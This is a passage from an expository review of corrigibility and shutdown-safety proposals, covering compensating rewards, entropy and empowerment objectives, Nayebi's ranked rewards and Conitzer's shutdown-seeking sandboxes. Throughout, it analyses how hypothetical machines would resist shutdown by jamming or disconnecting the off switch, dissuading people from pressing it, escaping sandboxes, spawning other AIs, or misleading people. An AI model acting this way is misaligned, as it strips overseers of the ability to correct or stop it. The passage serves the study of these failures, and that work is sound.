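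The compensating reward also has to be accurate. If it is 5% too low, the machine complies only about once in 960 decisions. If it is 5% too high, the machine resists only about once in 960 decisions, but it may start looking for ways to get itself shut down. The reward also has to be updated when the machine's options change. If the machine later gains four more moves and the reward stays at 139 nats, the odds of compliance drop to 1 in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>.

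Even a correction term that compensates the agent exactly gives it no reason to keep the shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could write the software so that the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but it won't give up anything to do so, because the correction term makes up for whatever $U_S$ would lose. The correction term therefore fails the condition about the systems and other agents that the agent builds.

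Compensating the agent for a button press can also give it a reason to press the button itself. In another of their examples, a coin toss gives the agent 10 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press is 10 and the agent gets 10 either way. A compensated path-entropy maximizer could do the same with a coin that sends it either to a hall with eight moves or to a passage with one. At γ = 0.99, the arm would raise its expected score from 104 nats to 208.

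### Short horizons and safe defaults

Shortening the machine's horizon removes most of its reason to resist without giving it a reason to obey, so as γ falls to zero, its chance of complying in a choice between complying and resisting rises only to 50%. A very short-sighted machine that can always reach the switch also soon turns itself off unasked, which violates the condition against causing shutdown. A short horizon also makes the machine useless for anything that takes planning, including finding its own food. Thornley describes the same trade-off between patience and willingness to shut down.

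A relative entropy objective looks more promising, because it makes the machine follow its default policy at any horizon. If the default shuts down on request, tells the truth and repairs broken shutdown buttons, the machine will too. In principle, it can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. But the designer has to write that behavior into the default, and the objective gives the machine no additional drive to behave well in situations that the default handles badly.

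A task reward can also easily override the machine's default. With such a reward, the probability of each action is proportional to its default probability times the exponential of its reward. Suppose the default probability of complying is 99% and resisting yields 10 nats more reward. The odds of resisting are then $e^{10}/99$, or about 220 to 1. Setting the default probability of resistance to exactly zero would prevent it whatever the reward, but the designer would have to think of every way of resisting.

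Another approach changes what the entropy measures. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between lives of different lengths. Their training rewards *neutrality*, which is the entropy of the length of the agent's life:

$$-\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l) .$$

Two objectives can both be entropies and still lead to very different chances of survival. A neutral agent that can live for two steps or five chooses each half the time. A path-entropy maximizer with four moves at each step would have 4<sup>2</sup> = 16 two-step paths and 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 five-step paths, so without discounting it would choose the longer life 98% of the time.

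In small grid worlds, Cullen and colleagues' agents learned to be nearly neutral about how long they lived, while collecting close to the most coins possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up a lot, because they choose the shorter life half the time even when a longer one would let them collect a thousand times as many coins. This objection has less force against a machine whose only purpose is variety, but if that machine were neutral, it would no longer be maximizing path entropy.

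### Ranking safety above entropy

Nayebi's own solution replaces the single reward with five. In order of importance, the agent is rewarded for waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, if each safety reward has enough weight, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and never lies. A further theorem covers longer games and requires that any agents the original agent creates inherit the same five rewards.

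Path entropy could replace the task reward. If it can reach at most ln 4 nats in a round, the conditions of Nayebi's theorem require the weight on deference to be more than four times that maximum, or about 5.5. But the proof assumes that the task reward depends on what happens and not on how varied the agent's choices are. Action entropy breaks this assumption because it rises infinitely steeply as an action's probability increases from zero, so an agent that maximizes a weighted sum including it will always have some probability of disobeying. At the minimum weight, waiting scores 8 ln 4 nats higher than acting without approval, which makes each forbidden action about 65,000 times less likely than waiting. Doubling the weight makes each one about 4 billion times less likely. That may well be good enough, but it isn't the exact guarantee that Nayebi proves.

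Ranking safety strictly above entropy would avoid the leak. The machine would first discard every action that scores below the best on the safety rewards, then spread its choices over the rest, so entropy would only break ties. It would be corrigible because it would not maximize entropy when that conflicted with safety.

The proof for longer games also has limits. Raising the weight on deference is enough only when γ is below 1/2. Above that, Nayebi says, designers must limit the size of the rewards in some other way. The bound on the chance of failure also loosens quickly. At γ = 0.4, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about 6,400. Someone also has to measure honesty, deference and irreversible effects accurately enough for a machine to learn them. Nayebi treats this as an ordinary machine-learning problem, which seems optimistic for machines able to mislead the people who grade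 them.

### Machines that want to be off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the AI a primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of helping people, which it pursues when it can't get itself shut down. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had argued for a similar arrangement, in which an AI that learned to escape human control would shut itself down.

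Conitzer's design has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one, which is deliberately weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI out. A simple, reliable off switch sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. If they worry about manipulation, for instance, they could let the AI out of the inner sandbox if it solves puzzles about what people are thinking, provided the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person. If they worry about internet access, they could set up a website that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it.

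To use this design with a path-entropy maximizer, the designer would have to value being off above the best possible running life, which for four moves at γ = 0.99 means more than 139 nats. Path entropy would then affect the machine's behavior only while it is locked in. But a machine that varies its actions will eventually try everything, so it would open a lock with 10,000 combinations by luck after about 10,000 tries, without any dangerous ability. The designer would therefore need locks that a skilled machine could open easily but that would rarely open by accident.

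The proposal deliberately breaks Soares and colleagues' condition that the agent should have no reason to cause its own shutdown. They imposed it because an agent that can't reach its button might do something harmful to make people press it. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks. Conitzer adds other worries. The AI might create further AIs to make sure it stays off, or spend a long time rearranging the world before it acts. People might respond to each shutdown by restarting it behind a stronger lock, until the lock no longer opened in time. They might also come to depend on an AI that later finds the switch.

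### Counting people's options instead

If a machine has to keep options open, they could be someone else's. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed three measures to do the work of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots must protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. All three are forms of empowerment:

- *human empowerment*, the influence of a person's actions on what that person later senses;
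- *human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, the influence of the person's actions on what the robot later senses;
- *robot empowerment*, the influence of the robot's actions on what the robot later senses.

A robot that maximizes human empowerment can help without instructions. In one simulation, a laser that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's way. The person has the most empowerment when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot would move there. It would do this only when the person is close enough to want to pass.

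Robot empowerment has the opposite effect. In another simulation, a safety mechanism stops the robot whenever it gets too close to a person. The robot's empowerment falls to zero inside that distance, which gives it a reason to keep away from people. Similarly, a companion character in a computer game avoided standing in the player's line of fire because the player could shoot it. The researchers reduced this avoidance by having the companion assume that the player would never destroy it.

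Transfer empowerment comes closest to giving a robot a reason to stay correctable. It peaks in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot by stepping forward or let it move by stepping back. A robot that maximized it would stay where a person could stop it. But Salge and Polani observe that the robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring, because two agents can't both fully control where the robot is.

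But a robot can respond to a person without obeying them. Salge and Polani say that it doesn't matter which response the robot gives to each of the person's actions, as long as it is consistent. A robot that always speeds up when someone signals "stop" would therefore score as well as one that always stops. People could learn to signal the opposite of what they want, but they would hardly call the robot corrigible.

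The three measures also have to be weighed against one another. If human empowerment always came first, the other two would almost never affect the choice of action, because some action nearly always increases human empowerment slightly. Salge and Polani discuss using a weighted sum instead. With one such sum, the game companion saved itself first, while the player took minor damage, and then killed the player's attackers. They suspect that a robot maximizing human empowerment over a long enough horizon would preserve itself anyway, since it can't protect people later if it no longer works. Dropping the robot empowerment measure might therefore not remove self-preservation. They also consider the kill switch crude, because a robot may be doing something vital when it is stopped.

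A more ambitious argument is that human empowerment could be nearly the whole objective. If almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, a machine can serve people by making them more powerful, without learning their values. Correction would then matter less, because people need to correct a machine only if its objective is wrong.

One counterexample to the argument is a person at a keyboard that encrypts every keystroke and uses the result to determine the future of the universe. Different keystrokes lead to different universes, so the person has enormous empowerment and path entropy, but can't steer toward a future they want. People also sometimes prefer less power, for example so that a slip of the finger can't ruin everything or so that others have a say. A machine with the goal of giving people power would probably begin by gathering power for itself as a means, which would make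 it hard to distinguish from one seeking power only for itself.

### A button worth keeping but not worth pressing

A small example, not taken from the literature, shows what happens to the off switch when a machine maximizes a person's path entropy. The person acts for two steps. While the machine runs, it gives the person three options at each step, and the off switch adds a fourth. Once the machine is off, the person has only one option.

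Without the button, the person has 3 × 3 = 9 paths. With it, each of the three ordinary first moves leads to four options at the second step, which makes 12 paths, and pressing the button at the first step adds one more, for a total of 13. The person's path entropy therefore rises from ln 9 to ln 13 nats, so the machine has a reason to preserve the button and even to repair it, which is more than compensation achieves.

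Suppose the person is about to press the button at the first step. Pressing it leaves one path, while any other move leaves four. The machine therefore has a reason to talk the person out of pressing it. If the machine can jam the button during the press, that leaves the person at least three options instead of one. The machine meets the requirement to maintain the button but fails the requirements not to manipulate people or prevent the press.

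More time makes this worse. Over ten steps, the person has 59,049 paths without the button and 88,573 with it. The ratio is just under 1.5 and never exceeds it, so having the button never adds more than ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. But the loss from pressing it at the first step keeps growing, from 1.4 nats with two steps to 10.3 nats with ten.

The machine might score even higher by cutting the button's wire and leaving the button on the wall. If pressing a disconnected button counts as a separate action, the person has 4 × 4 = 16 paths over two steps, more than with a working button. Merging actions that have the same effect would solve this, but it wouldn't stop the machine from discouraging people who want to press a working button.

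The machine would favor shutdown if its model showed that it was limiting people's options. Suppose they have one option while it runs and three once it is off. Pressing the button at the first step then leaves three paths, and not pressing it leaves two. But people most need an off switch when the machine's model is wrong, and a machine whose model wrongly shows that it is helping will try to stop them from turning it off.

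### Measuring power by what people can achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid some of these problems by measuring whether people can attain goals. They cautiously suggest that such an objective may be safer than maximizing a utility function directly. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives the measure from a long list of axioms. A person's power, and the combined power of everyone at one moment, are

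$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta} , \qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h} .$$

$C_h(g)$ is the discounted probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$ when trying to, given how people actually behave, including their mistakes. The sum runs over a wide range of possible goals, so the machine doesn't need to know which ones the person has. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to goals that people can attain reliably. Someone who can choose freely among 1,000 outcomes has about 10 bits of power, while someone at the encrypting keyboard, who gets one of them more or less at random, has almost none.

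The parameter ξ protects whoever has the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with one bit each have a combined power of 0. If the machine takes away one person's only bit and raises the other to ten, the total falls slightly below 0, and it would stay below 0 however much the other person gained. This addresses the harm that Yang and colleagues found, where an assistant empowered its user at a bystander's expense, as long as the machine counts the bystander among the people it serves.

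Heitzig and Potham's machine favors higher-scoring actions with a strength that the designer sets, rather than always picking the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has missed something important. They show that it will often behave as its operators would like. If a person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the machine may ask for one confirmation before it carries out an order that it can't undo. It will also make binding promises about its future behavior when it can, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. At the outset, 13 paths are better than 9, so a machine that could bind itself never to jam the button would have a reason to make that promise before anyone reached for the button.

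But Heitzig and Potham's analysis of off switches gives much the same result as the two-step example. They consider a machine that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and a person who has more power while the machine is active. For most settings of the model, the machine disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use either button or would lose too much power without the machine's help. The researchers list corrigibility among the likely benefits, but a machine that becomes harder to pause as it becomes more useful, and that nobody can permanently shut down, fails Soares and colleagues' first criterion. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the machine might give people false beliefs about one another to help them coordinate, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

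The opposite idea is to give a machine an ordinary task and penalize its empowerment, so that it has less reason to gather power along the way. The penalty has to apply to the options the machine has. If it applied only to how varied the machine's behavior is, the machine could escape it by becoming perfectly predictable while keeping every option. But penalizing all its options would hinder the task, since a machine that delivers coffee needs some control over the coffee. Designers would have to exempt what the task involves and penalize control over everything else, including the off switch.
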